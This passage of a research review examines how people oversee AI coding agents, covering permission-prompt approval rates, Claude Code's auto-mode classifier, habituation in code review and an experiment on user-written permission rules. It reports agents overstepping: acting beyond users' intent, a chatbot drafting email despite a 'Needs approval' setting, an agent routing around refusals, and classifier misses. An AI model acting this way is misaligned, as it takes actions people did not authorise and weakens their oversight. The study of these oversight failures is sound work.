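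Some customers wanted such a tool before it existed. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who had begun building one, with a small model that approved the routine 90 per cent of actions and sent the rest to a person. All this suggests that Anthropic might have made the same change even if users had approved far fewer prompts. The approval record strengthened the case for the change, but it is hard to show that it was the deciding factor.

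### What a high approval rate can and cannot show

One would expect a high approval rate if most requests are harmless. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks for something dangerous. A perfect reviewer with no other objections would approve 99.9 per cent of prompts, and someone who never read them would approve 100 per cent, so it would be hard to distinguish the two by their approval rates.

Claude Code's users refuse about 30 of every 1,000 prompts. In this example, at least 29 of those refusals must have some reason other than danger. That fits the results of *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-five per cent said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

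Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. To support its view that people are not really reviewing the prompts, it points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. However, rejecting a plan is a different kind of act from vetoing a command.

One would expect even users who read every command with care to reject plans more often than commands. A plan usually describes a whole task in ordinary language, so the user can judge it against what they wanted. Users reject a plan by choosing "No, keep planning" and then telling Claude what to change, so someone who likes nine tenths of a plan may well reject it. By contrast, rejecting a command without a comment stops the agent's turn. Many of the people who see plans asked for one, so they have already decided to review something.

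The gap also suggests that users are quite willing to refuse the agent's requests when they have an opinion about what it is asking to do. Salerno and colleagues distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach, and current command prompts are poor at letting users rule out an approach. After one of their interviewees refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether that route respected the refusals.

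Users can also control an agent by interrupting or correcting it, as well as by refusing a prompt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study, in which new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. In a separate dataset of real sessions, *SWE-chat* (2026) finds that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns, depending on how they worked, and corrected it even more often after a turn had ended. This kind of supervision works well for a misguided redesign but is little help with a command that deletes a database in a second.

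Asking or testing people directly gives better evidence of inattention. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 64 per cent of respondents said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For single types, the share ranged from 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Of these developers, 61 per cent often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the rest, a difference that chance could explain.

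Knowing about the risks did not make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent said they often approved some actions without a close look, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. These figures are self-reported, but the researchers have no product to defend, and their results support Anthropic's claim that many approvals are careless, though not the stronger claim that nobody reads the prompts.

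### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's most direct evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom it hired through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers used Claude Code in an environment set up for the experiment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

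The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the danger, so readers can calculate how often both did and how often neither did.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
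| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have added very little in this experiment, stopping 943 commands instead of the 937 that the classifier blocked alone. A second check is most useful for commands the classifier lets through, but the testers refused only 5 per cent of those, compared with about 15 per cent of the commands it blocked. This is probably because the commands that got past the classifier also looked harmless to the testers.

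The testers also did worse as prompts accumulated. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Habituation is the natural explanation, but the later group may also have contained more careless testers from the start, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Random timing of the dangerous prompt would not by itself remove this problem if slow readers never reached 50 prompts.

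Even at the start, the testers missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands. Fatigue within the session can explain the fall from 17 to 5 per cent, but not the much larger gap between 17 and 89. Some testers may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from earlier work. Others may not have recognised the danger, and asking them less often would not have solved that.

The testers also had little reason to worry, because the code was not theirs and the environment existed only for the study, so a destructive command would have harmed nothing they cared about. Developers who could lose a week of their own work may read more closely. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and real developers hurry too. The 13.6 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often people catch dangerous commands in their own projects, though only a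 very large correction would bring it near 89 per cent.

A fair comparison of the two rates also requires knowing how often each reviewer blocks harmless commands, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous one. Anthropic does not give the testers' refusal rate for ordinary prompts. Its March article reports that an earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 routine actions by the company's own staff, so the classifier's high block rate probably does not come from indiscriminate blocking.

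Anthropic commissioned the experiment, built the classifier and benefits if people trust it. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as the announcement, the programmer Willison (2026) agrees that automated review is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But Willison also points to the 11 per cent of dangerous commands that the classifier would have allowed, and asks for more independent confirmation of the company's wider security claims.

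### Harder cases for the classifier

The experiment used commands that were clearly dangerous whatever the user had wanted. In real work, the same command can be fine or harmful depending on what the user agreed to. For the March article, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which its agent had tried to go further than the user intended. The classifier in use at the time let through about nine of them (17 per cent). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent.

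In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent to the new action. Automated review can therefore repeat the problem it is meant to solve. Anthropic now tells users who want to clear a block to name the specific action and what makes it dangerous. This approval covers one action unless the user says it should last.

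The March article concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully. The August announcement instead compares the classifier with the average user. Both statements can be true, and a single default has to serve both careful reviewers and average users.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. An AI model graded both the harm and how clearly the user had requested the action.

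However, users chose their own modes, and they may keep manual approval for their riskiest work. One cloud engineer in Vorwerck's article leaves auto mode whenever a session touches live infrastructure and checks each command by hand. If many people do the same, the manual sessions contained more chances to cause serious harm, and the comparison makes the classifier look better than it is. Unlike the experiment, the comparison uses sessions from real projects, but without random assignment it cannot establish that the mode caused the difference.

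### How other agents ask

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 permission systems from the research literature and five commercial products that the researchers tried in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (an agent that works with files on the user's computer), ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. It finds that commercial agents tend to offer either constant prompts or an automated reviewer that users can barely see or control. Claude Code was not tested, but the paper mentions its auto mode as an example of this problem.

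ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that its permission settings covered, and the authors found no way to grant it in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. Codex had an automated reviewer that was off by default, and users could turn it on or off for a session. Codex users probably get tired of prompts too, but OpenAI still had prompts as the default at the time. This suggests that users' approvals do not force a company to adopt automated review, and that the choice of default depends a good deal on the company.

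In the Claude chatbot, Michael and Roesner set the permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval" so that Claude would ask them first. Claude created a draft without asking, and when they asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool entirely.

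Some approvals in Claude Cowork were unusually hard to take back. Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to revoke its access to a folder. New sessions started without that access, but an old session still had it when reopened. The only permanent remedies were the operating system's own controls, where they existed, or uninstalling the app.

The research systems were often worse in this respect. Only six of the 21 clearly let people change or revoke a permission. Two others updated their rules from users' answers, but users could not prevent or reverse the updates. Researchers had put more effort into reducing the number of questions, which 12 of the systems tried to do, than into letting people change permissions. The survey describes products as they were before Anthropic's August and October changes, and companies often revise such settings.

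### Leaving the new default

When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code sets aside rules that would allow almost any program to run, including the interpreter rules that many people had written. These rules stay suspended at least as long as the session is in auto mode. Narrow rules, such as one that allows only `npm test`, stay in force. Users' early approvals therefore did not lock them in, since the new default overrides the broadest ones.

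However, Claude Code doesn't change the settings file, so the broad rules apply again as soon as the user returns to Manual mode. A user who switches back to review commands personally may find that Python commands still run without a prompt because of a rule they wrote months earlier. In auto mode, the classifier would at least have checked those commands. To get full manual review, the user has to both change the mode and delete the rule.

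Users can change the mode with Shift+Tab, and a line in a settings file makes Manual mode the default for every new session. Administrators can fix a default for their organisation or disable auto mode. People who had already set another default keep it, though Claude Code may ask them once whether they want to switch. All of this is evidence against lock-in in the strict sense.

People who had never chosen a mode stay in the new default unless they change it. In the terminal, Claude Code shows a notice about the new default once, at the top of the first session that starts in it. After that, the status bar shows the current mode, but no prompt offers a chance to reconsider. Command prompts include an option to switch from Manual to auto mode, but users in auto mode rarely see a prompt that could offer a switch back.

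The new mode also creates lasting defaults. The first time Claude uses its file-reading tools outside the project's folders, Claude Code asks the user whether to allow it. The user can allow all such reads from then on, block them in every later session and mode, or pick one of two answers that apply only to the current read. As with a phone's first prompt for location data, a single answer can govern many later situations, but here the user can choose to be asked again.

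The change also affects the evidence for any future decision about the default. While most people worked in Manual mode, Anthropic could see what they approved and refused. From now on, Manual mode users will increasingly be people who chose it, and they may well refuse more. Whether their approval rate drops to 90 per cent or stays at 97, it will not show how often the average user would approve requests. To find out, Anthropic would have to give manual prompts to a random group of people who had not asked for them.

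## Code reviewers who approve more and comment less

Programmers who share code usually propose changes in a pull request, which a colleague reviews before anyone merges it into the shared version. On GitHub, a site that hosts such projects, the reviewer sees what the change adds and removes, and can write inline comments on particular lines. The reviewer then approves the change, asks for revisions, or comments without giving a verdict. If the author revises the code, the reviewer may review it again, and GitHub records each round separately.

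AI agents now open many pull requests. A saved rule in Claude Code applies to later requests, but approving a pull request settles only that one, so any default has to form in the reviewer's habits.

### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for such a habit in AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents sent to popular GitHub projects in the first seven months of 2025. They selected the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. These reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews in total, with a median of 17 each.

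The researchers put each reviewer's reviews in chronological order and split them at the midpoint. Reviewers approved 30.1 per cent of the time in the first half and 36.8 per cent in the second. About 52 per cent of them approved more often in the second half, 28 per cent approved less often, and the rest did not change.

The researchers also divided each history into ten equal parts. Approval rose from 27.9 per cent in the first to 42.4 per cent in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. These approval rates are lower than the 97 per cent for Claude Code's prompts, mainly because more than half of the reviews were comments without a verdict. Among reviews that gave a verdict, approvals rose from about 71 to 88 per cent.

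Reviewers also wrote 22 per cent fewer inline comments per review, with the average falling from 1.01 in the first decile to 0.79 in the last. Reviewers whose approval rate had risen by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment fewer per review, while those with a steady approval rate wrote about as many as before.

Yet the median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours in the early half to 13.5 hours in the late half. A pull request can wait unread for most of that time, so the increase does not necessarily mean that reviewers spent longer reading.

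### The comparison with human-written code

Reviewers becoming more lenient towards everyone doesn't explain the rise in approvals of agents' code, because the approval rate for human code fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues checked this by collecting 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' code 30.7 per cent of the time and human code 37.8 per cent of the time. By June they approved agents' code about ten percentage points more often, and their approval rate for human code had fallen to 29.1 per cent.

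The human-written code may also have changed. If teams gave agents more of the routine work, the changes left to people would have been harder to approve. The monthly figures also don't follow the same people from month to month. The typical size of agents' pull requests stayed flat, so reviewers were not just approving smaller changes, but a 50-line change can be trivial or dangerous.

Yu and colleagues also found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did. This counts against the idea that reviewers were only responding to better agents, since improvements from new versions would follow the calendar date. But each reviewer's experience increases over time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

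### Trust, workload or habit

The researchers consider three explanations. Reviewers may be adjusting their trust to match the agents' record, or they may have grown used to similar requests. They may also be overloaded, settling for approval because a growing queue leaves less time for each pull request.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation under a growing workload as the explanation for why reviewers approve more and comment less. They argue that reviewers who were only calibrating their trust would approve more often but inspect the code as closely as before. But someone with good reason to trust a source also has good reason to check it less, so calibration and habituation both predict fewer comments.

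Approving more and commenting less are also linked partly because of how reviews are recorded. A review without a verdict normally contains a comment, but an approval doesn't have to. A reviewer who moves from commenting to approving may therefore write less while still reading every line. Better code also gives careful reviewers less to comment on.

Some comments are instructions rather than criticism. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) sorted human comments on pull requests in projects that received code from both agents and people. On agents' pull requests, 26 per cent of the comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2 per cent on people's. Comments may therefore have declined partly because agents needed fewer instructions.

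*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up to the June paper, examined what the same reviewers wrote. Although they wrote fewer comments, the variety of their vocabulary, their technical detail and their use of questions or suggested changes showed no steady decline, and the average comment stayed at about 17 or 18 words. The paper also describes the overall rise in approval as small, at 0.25 standard deviations, and notes that better code may have contributed.

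The best evidence for workload as an explanation comes from a software company that asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but approved about twice as many pull requests without comment. The share of pull requests that received a human review with a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent.

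These reviewers seem to have spread a fixed amount of attention over more work, which can happen without habituation. The longer waits in the GitHub data suggest that queues were growing there too. But overloaded reviewers may also stop noticing what they approve, and the company's records cannot rule that out.

Each explanation implies a different way to restore scrutiny. An overloaded reviewer should comment more when the queue shrinks, and a calibrated one should look harder after a serious defect comes to light. A habituated reviewer might need a break or a request that looks different. Neither study varied these conditions.

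Yu and colleagues also did not measure code quality over time. If the share of reviews in which the code deserved approval had risen from 28 to 42 per cent, the rise in the reviewers' approval rate would have been exactly right. If that share had stayed at 28 per cent, the same rise would have meant about 14 undeserved approvals in every 100 reviews. The approvals themselves cannot be used to measure quality. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used an automated tool to check 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents and concluded that getting merged is not a reliable sign of quality.

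### Habituation to security warnings

Laboratory studies of computer security warnings show habituation more directly. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity, to study how the brain's response to a warning weakens with repetition (*Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*). The review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes another imaging study in which activity in visual areas dropped markedly at the second viewing. In a further experiment, the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures.

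Part of that fall is sensible, because people don't need 15 seconds to reread a familiar message. The danger is that they will also spend only two seconds on a new warning that looks like the old one.

Pull requests contain different code each time, so the imaging results do not apply to them directly. However, the layout, the style of an agent's description and, often, the experience of finding nothing wrong do repeat. Permission prompts are more similar to the laboratory warnings, which is consistent with the growing lapses of Anthropic's testers and the fatigue that developers reported to Salerno and colleagues.

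### How a clean record can mislead

Reviewers need evidence to judge how far to trust an agent, and a typical reviewer in the GitHub data had little. Suppose a reviewer checks 17 pull requests, the median number, and finds no defects. If a share *p* of the agent's pull requests is defective and the reviewer would notice every defect, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁷, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 16 per cent. At the 95 per cent confidence level, 17 reviews without a defect are therefore still consistent with a defect rate of up to about 16 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 consecutive reviews without a defect.

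Real reviewers miss defects, so a clean record is even weaker evidence. Suppose 10 of every 100 pull requests are defective and reviewers never reject good code. The table compares a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of defects with one who catches 30 per cent.

| Per 100 pull requests | Catches 80% | Catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Defects the reviewer finds | 8 | 3 |
| Defects that get through | 2 | 7 |
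| Approvals | 92 | 97 |
| Chance of finding no defect in any 17 reviews | 24% | 60% |

If a reviewer went from catching 80 per cent of defects to catching 30 per cent, the recorded failure rate would fall from 8 to 3 per cent. The agent would seem to have improved, although the code was no better and more than three times as many defects were getting through. The better record then seems to justify the reduced scrutiny that produced it. For a reviewer who catches only 30 per cent of defects, 17 clean reviews are compatible with a true defect rate as high as about 54 per cent (16.2 divided by 0.3).

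A reviewer still gives an answer every time, unlike the phone predictor that stopped prompting. But as the reviewer scrutinizes the code less, each answer carries less information about it.

A defect that surfaces later could show a reviewer that an approval was a mistake, provided the reviewer hears about it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) found that when agents' merged code was later fixed, the agent that wrote it opened the fix about 70 per cent of the time. The original reviewer may never learn of the defect unless they also review the fix.

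Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, rechecking long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers their own approval trend alongside later defects. Those defects are evidence that does not depend on what the reviewer noticed. A team could also plant a few known defects, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands, and measure how many its reviewers catch.

### The case for approving more

Reviewers may have started out too suspicious. Most of the 239 practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners reviewing human-written code. Participants looked longer at passages labelled as AI-written, up to 60 per cent longer for more complex code, and scanned them just as closely. The study observed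 a single session, so it is better evidence of how people begin than of how they review after dozens of reviews.

If reviewers were too suspicious at first, some of the later rise in approval was a correction. This fits the January figures, which show that they approved agents' code less often than people's. But a correction alone doesn't explain why they approved agents' code more often than people's by June, unless it had become better than people's or easier to judge. Developers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them, in which case more of the agents' code would have deserved approval.

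Some studies of merged code support this view. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people, all from popular Python projects. They traced the lines repaired in later bug fixes back to the changes that had introduced them. Agents' pull requests introduced bugs no more often than people's, and the agents' rate fell as projects gained experience with them. Part of that decline may be due to people having had less time to find bugs in the newest changes.

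Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, estimated how often merged code was reverted, or undone, within 90 days. The rate was 11.5 per cent for human code, 6.1 per cent for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5 per cent for Cognition's Devin. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ clearly from the human rate. These figures are approximate because Kraishan identified reverts from the messages attached to later changes in each pull request's most-edited file, and some of those reverts may have undone something else.

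Together, these results make a good case that reviewers who gradually came to trust agents as much as their colleagues were being reasonable. The differences between agents fit this explanation less well. Yu and colleagues found that approval rose most for Copilot, by 9.1 percentage points, although people reverted its code about as often as human code. Approval rose only 1.8 points for Codex, whose code people reverted least often. But the Codex figure is very uncertain and comes from 51 reviewers who started with a higher approval rate, so this is weak evidence that reviewers' trust was poorly calibrated.

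### Defects after approval

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues reach a less favourable result. They searched for fixes made within 30 days of merging, then used human checks and an AI judge to confirm that each fix repaired the original change. Of agents' merged pull requests, 3.7 per cent needed such a fix, compared with 2.3 per cent of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents (95 per cent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

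This does not necessarily contradict the revert figures. Teams may fix an agent's faulty change when they would revert a person's, and the studies covered different projects and periods. The gap is also small in absolute terms, at between one and two extra fixes per 100 merged pull requests.

The same data do not show whether lighter review lets more defects through, because difficult changes attract both more discussion and more bugs. Across all projects, the pull requests that later needed a fix had received slightly less review. Within a single project, however, those with ten times as many review comments and other review activity had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix.

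At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts and follow-up fixes did not become more common as human review declined. But over the same period, the share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The automated reviewers may have caught problems that people no longer looked for, so the stable rates do not show that reducing human scrutiny was harmless.

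None of these studies tracks defects by the approver's experience, which would be the most useful test of the three explanations. If code of the same difficulty and initial quality failed more often after a reviewer's fiftieth approval than after their fifth, that would mean scrutiny had fallen too far. Otherwise, the comments that reviewers stopped making had probably caught few problems.

### Whether early approvals set the habit

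More than a quarter of the reviewers became less approving, and 52 of the 400 never approved anything, so early approvals clearly did not lead every reviewer to keep approving. To find out whether early luck mattered for the rest, researchers could compare people whose first few pull requests from an agent happened to be clean with people who encountered a serious defect early on, and check whether the two groups still differ after 50 reviews of similar code. Yu and colleagues did not make this comparison.

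There is also no sign that anyone steered these reviewers towards approval. Companies that sell coding agents benefit when people accept the agents' code, but none of the three explanations requires anyone to persuade the reviewers. In the table's example, the reviewer's falling catch rate is enough to improve the agent's record.

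## An experiment with permission rules written in advance

Phone users, Claude Code users and code reviewers all built up their defaults one answer at a time, usually while busy with something else. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people are better protected when they set their defaults deliberately, before the agent starts work. The 113 participants were in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Those who wrote their own rules blocked less overreach than those who answered each request as it came.

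### Eighteen actions in one day

Participants supervised a scripted AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, a trip to the airport and some travel planning. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were needed to do what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Yan did not tell participants which actions were overreach.

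Everyone started by judging eight examples, two for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. For each example they chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never". These answers did not affect what the assistant did later.

One group then allowed or denied each action. For another group, an AI model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. The third group wrote one rule for each of four kinds of consequence, choosing between allow, ask and never, and the assistant followed these rules during the day. These options are similar to the settings that Michael and Roesner found in the Claude chatbot. Five low-risk actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside the four categories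 and ran automatically for this group.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). After correction for six comparisons, only the larger difference was statistically significant. All three groups let nearly all the necessary actions through, so the other two groups did not block more overreach just by refusing everything.

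The rules reduced the number of prompts, but the saving in total time was small enough to be due to chance. Rule-writers spent about 98 seconds answering prompts and 31 seconds writing the rules. Since they would write the rules only once, they might save more time over several days.

### How the decisions came back

The 35 rule-writers wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 "never" and 10 "allow". Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories. An "ask" rule leaves the default as it would be without a rule, so only 26 rules settled anything in advance.

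With seven overreach actions per person, the assistant attempted 245 in this group. The table follows them from the rule to the result.

| Rule | Attempts | Carried out | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that the assistant carried out, or about 90 per cent. The "allow" rules permitted the other 15.

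Rule-writers also approved each of the seven actions more often than the other groups. The next table shows the approval rate for each action among people who saw a prompt for it. Everyone in the first two groups saw a prompt for every action, but rule-writers saw one only if they had chosen "ask" for that action's category.

| Overreach action | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
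|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

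Most people in every group approved the call to the airport, and many of them may have found it helpful. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task did not call for it, whether or not the participant welcomed it. But the result holds when this action is excluded, with approval rates of 32, 40 and 61 per cent.

### Stating a preference and committing to a rule

Yan attributes the large number of "ask" rules to the difference between having a preference and committing to a rule. Someone may be sure they do not want an assistant to buy a lounge pass they never asked for, yet hesitate to forbid all spending because that would also stop it from booking their ride.

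Participants' answers to the opening examples give a rough idea of how often this happened. In 66 cases, a rule-writer gave different answers to the two examples in a category, and 53 of these cases became "ask" rules. In another 52, the person answered "Ask me first" both times, and 51 became "ask" rules. In the remaining 22, the person gave the same firm answer twice, but turned it into a rule only 11 times and chose "ask" 10 times.

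Nearly half of the "ask" rules came from people whose answer depended on the case, and nearly half from people who had already wanted to be asked. About one in eleven came from people whose answers had been consistently firm. Two examples per category cannot capture all of a person's views on spending or privacy, but these figures suggest that broad categories caused more of the problem than a general reluctance to commit.

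This explanation fits the private-information category less well. Both of its examples described access that the user had not requested, yet 23 of the 35 rule-writers chose "ask". If all 35 had chosen "never", the group would have blocked 54 per cent of overreach instead of 40, without losing any necessary actions. However, they could not have known that beforehand, and "never" did block necessary actions in other categories. The 16 "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions as well as the 31 overreach actions.

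Other studies also suggest that people commit more readily to narrow rules. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, had 16 people use two kinds of permission prompt. When "always allow" covered everything a tool could do, they chose it in 13.3 per cent of decisions. When it covered something narrower, such as one folder or recipient, they chose it in 46.3 per cent. The study was small, and the researchers had built the system with the narrower options. Participants also made these choices while responding to a real request during a task, which is easier than imagining future requests.

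Wu and colleagues asked people about specific pieces of data in a study of an imaginary assistant. The participants gave standing answers about 45 per cent of the time, while 19 per cent of Yan's rules were standing ones. Wu's participants chose "always share" for 56 per cent of entertainment data but 22 per cent of financial data.

Some people want to decide each time, however narrow the rule. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4 per cent of respondents refused blanket permissions and preferred to be asked every time. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students using a general-purpose agent, found that the students let the agent retrieve files freely, but nearly all wanted to confirm emails before it sent them. Yan's four categories mostly covered actions that, like sending email, are hard to undo or affect other people, so "ask" was often a reasonable choice.

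People who want to be asked about a request may still approve it. On 56 occasions, an "ask" rule prompted someone about a kind of overreach to which they had answered "Never" in the opening examples. They approved it 24 times. Some may have changed their minds on seeing the details, since $12 for insurance is easier to accept than an unspecified "add-on". Others may have paid less attention. Either way, what people say they would never allow is an unreliable guide to what they will approve. This is a reason to be cautious about the finding that 58.9 per cent of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information.

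### Why the rule-writers approved more

Choosing "ask" explains why the decisions came back, but not why the rule-writers then said yes more often than people who had no rules.

The opening examples alone cannot explain the difference, because all three groups judged them. The smaller number of prompts cannot explain it either, because the automated-review group saw about as many prompts as the rule-writers but approved 46 per cent of overreach, compared with 67 per cent for the rule-writers. If fatigue were the cause, the people who answered all 18 prompts should have approved the most, but they approved the least.

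Selection explains part of the difference. People who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, so the most cautious answers are missing from the 67 per cent. Counting actions blocked by "never" as refusals and those run under "allow" as approvals lowers the rate to 60 per cent. Even if the rule-writers had refused all 46 actions that their firm rules settled, they would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54 per cent. That is well above the 40 per cent for people asked to approve every action, but not far above the 46 per cent for automated review.

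The way Yan recruited people might also have affected the result. Yan first assigned participants to groups at random, but 19 of the 35 rule-writers came from a later round in which everyone wrote rules. Among participants from the first round alone, the gaps in blocking were slightly larger, at 25 and 19 points. Those estimates are imprecise because they include only 16 rule-writers, but they don't suggest that the later recruits produced the result.

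Writing rules may have made people feel more in control and therefore less careful. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, in *Misplaced Confidences*, found something similar when they asked students personal questions for a planned campus website. Students answered 80.8 per cent of the intrusive questions when they knew their profile would appear online, but only 61.5 per cent when a random draw would decide. The draw halved the risk of exposure but also reduced students' control over whether their profile was published. Yan's participants, however, reported similar levels of control in all three groups. A single question about control might miss a small difference, but these ratings do not support the idea that feeling more in control made people less careful.

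Another possible explanation is that the rule-writers had already thought about the category. Someone who chooses "ask" for spending has accepted that the assistant may sometimes spend money, provided it checks first. When it does check, it has met their condition, so the request may seem partly approved already. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment cannot test it, because the only group that wrote rules also received different instructions and saw a different selection of prompts.

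Deliberate persuasion is an unlikely explanation. Yan did not preselect any rule, and all three groups read the same neutral descriptions of the actions.

### What the result means for standing permissions

The experiment suggests that designers cannot assume that people who are offered rules will use them to set limits. It is not evidence against standing rules in general, because the firm prohibitions worked as written. Many Claude Code users write firm rules, but those rules allow commands, and people often write them after weeks of interruptions. Yan's participants had to choose before the assistant had interrupted them.

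Yan suggests that a system could learn from repeated answers to "ask" prompts and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm. This might help people who keep approving messages to the same friend. But in this experiment the system would also have learned from 133 approvals of overreach, including 17 for reading private messages. Like the permission predictors for phones and assistants, it could not distinguish considered approvals from careless ones.

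These results come from one session of about 11 minutes in which nobody could lose money or have their messages read. People would probably approve fewer lounge passes if they had to pay for them, which would lower the approval rates in every group but not necessarily remove the differences between groups. Those differences are less certain to hold for other requests, because the experiment used only seven overreach actions, all written for the study. The experiment also cannot show what happens after months of use, when people might revise their rules or stop reading the prompts.

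A follow-up could isolate the effect of writing rules by having one group write them and then prompting that group for every action anyway. If this group still approved more actions than a group without rules, the cause could not be which prompts they saw or how many. Another group could work under rules copied from earlier participants, so that they saw the same prompts as the people who wrote those rules but hadn't made the choices themselves. Researchers could also preselect "allow", "ask" or "never" at random to learn whether the starting rule determines which rule people keep.

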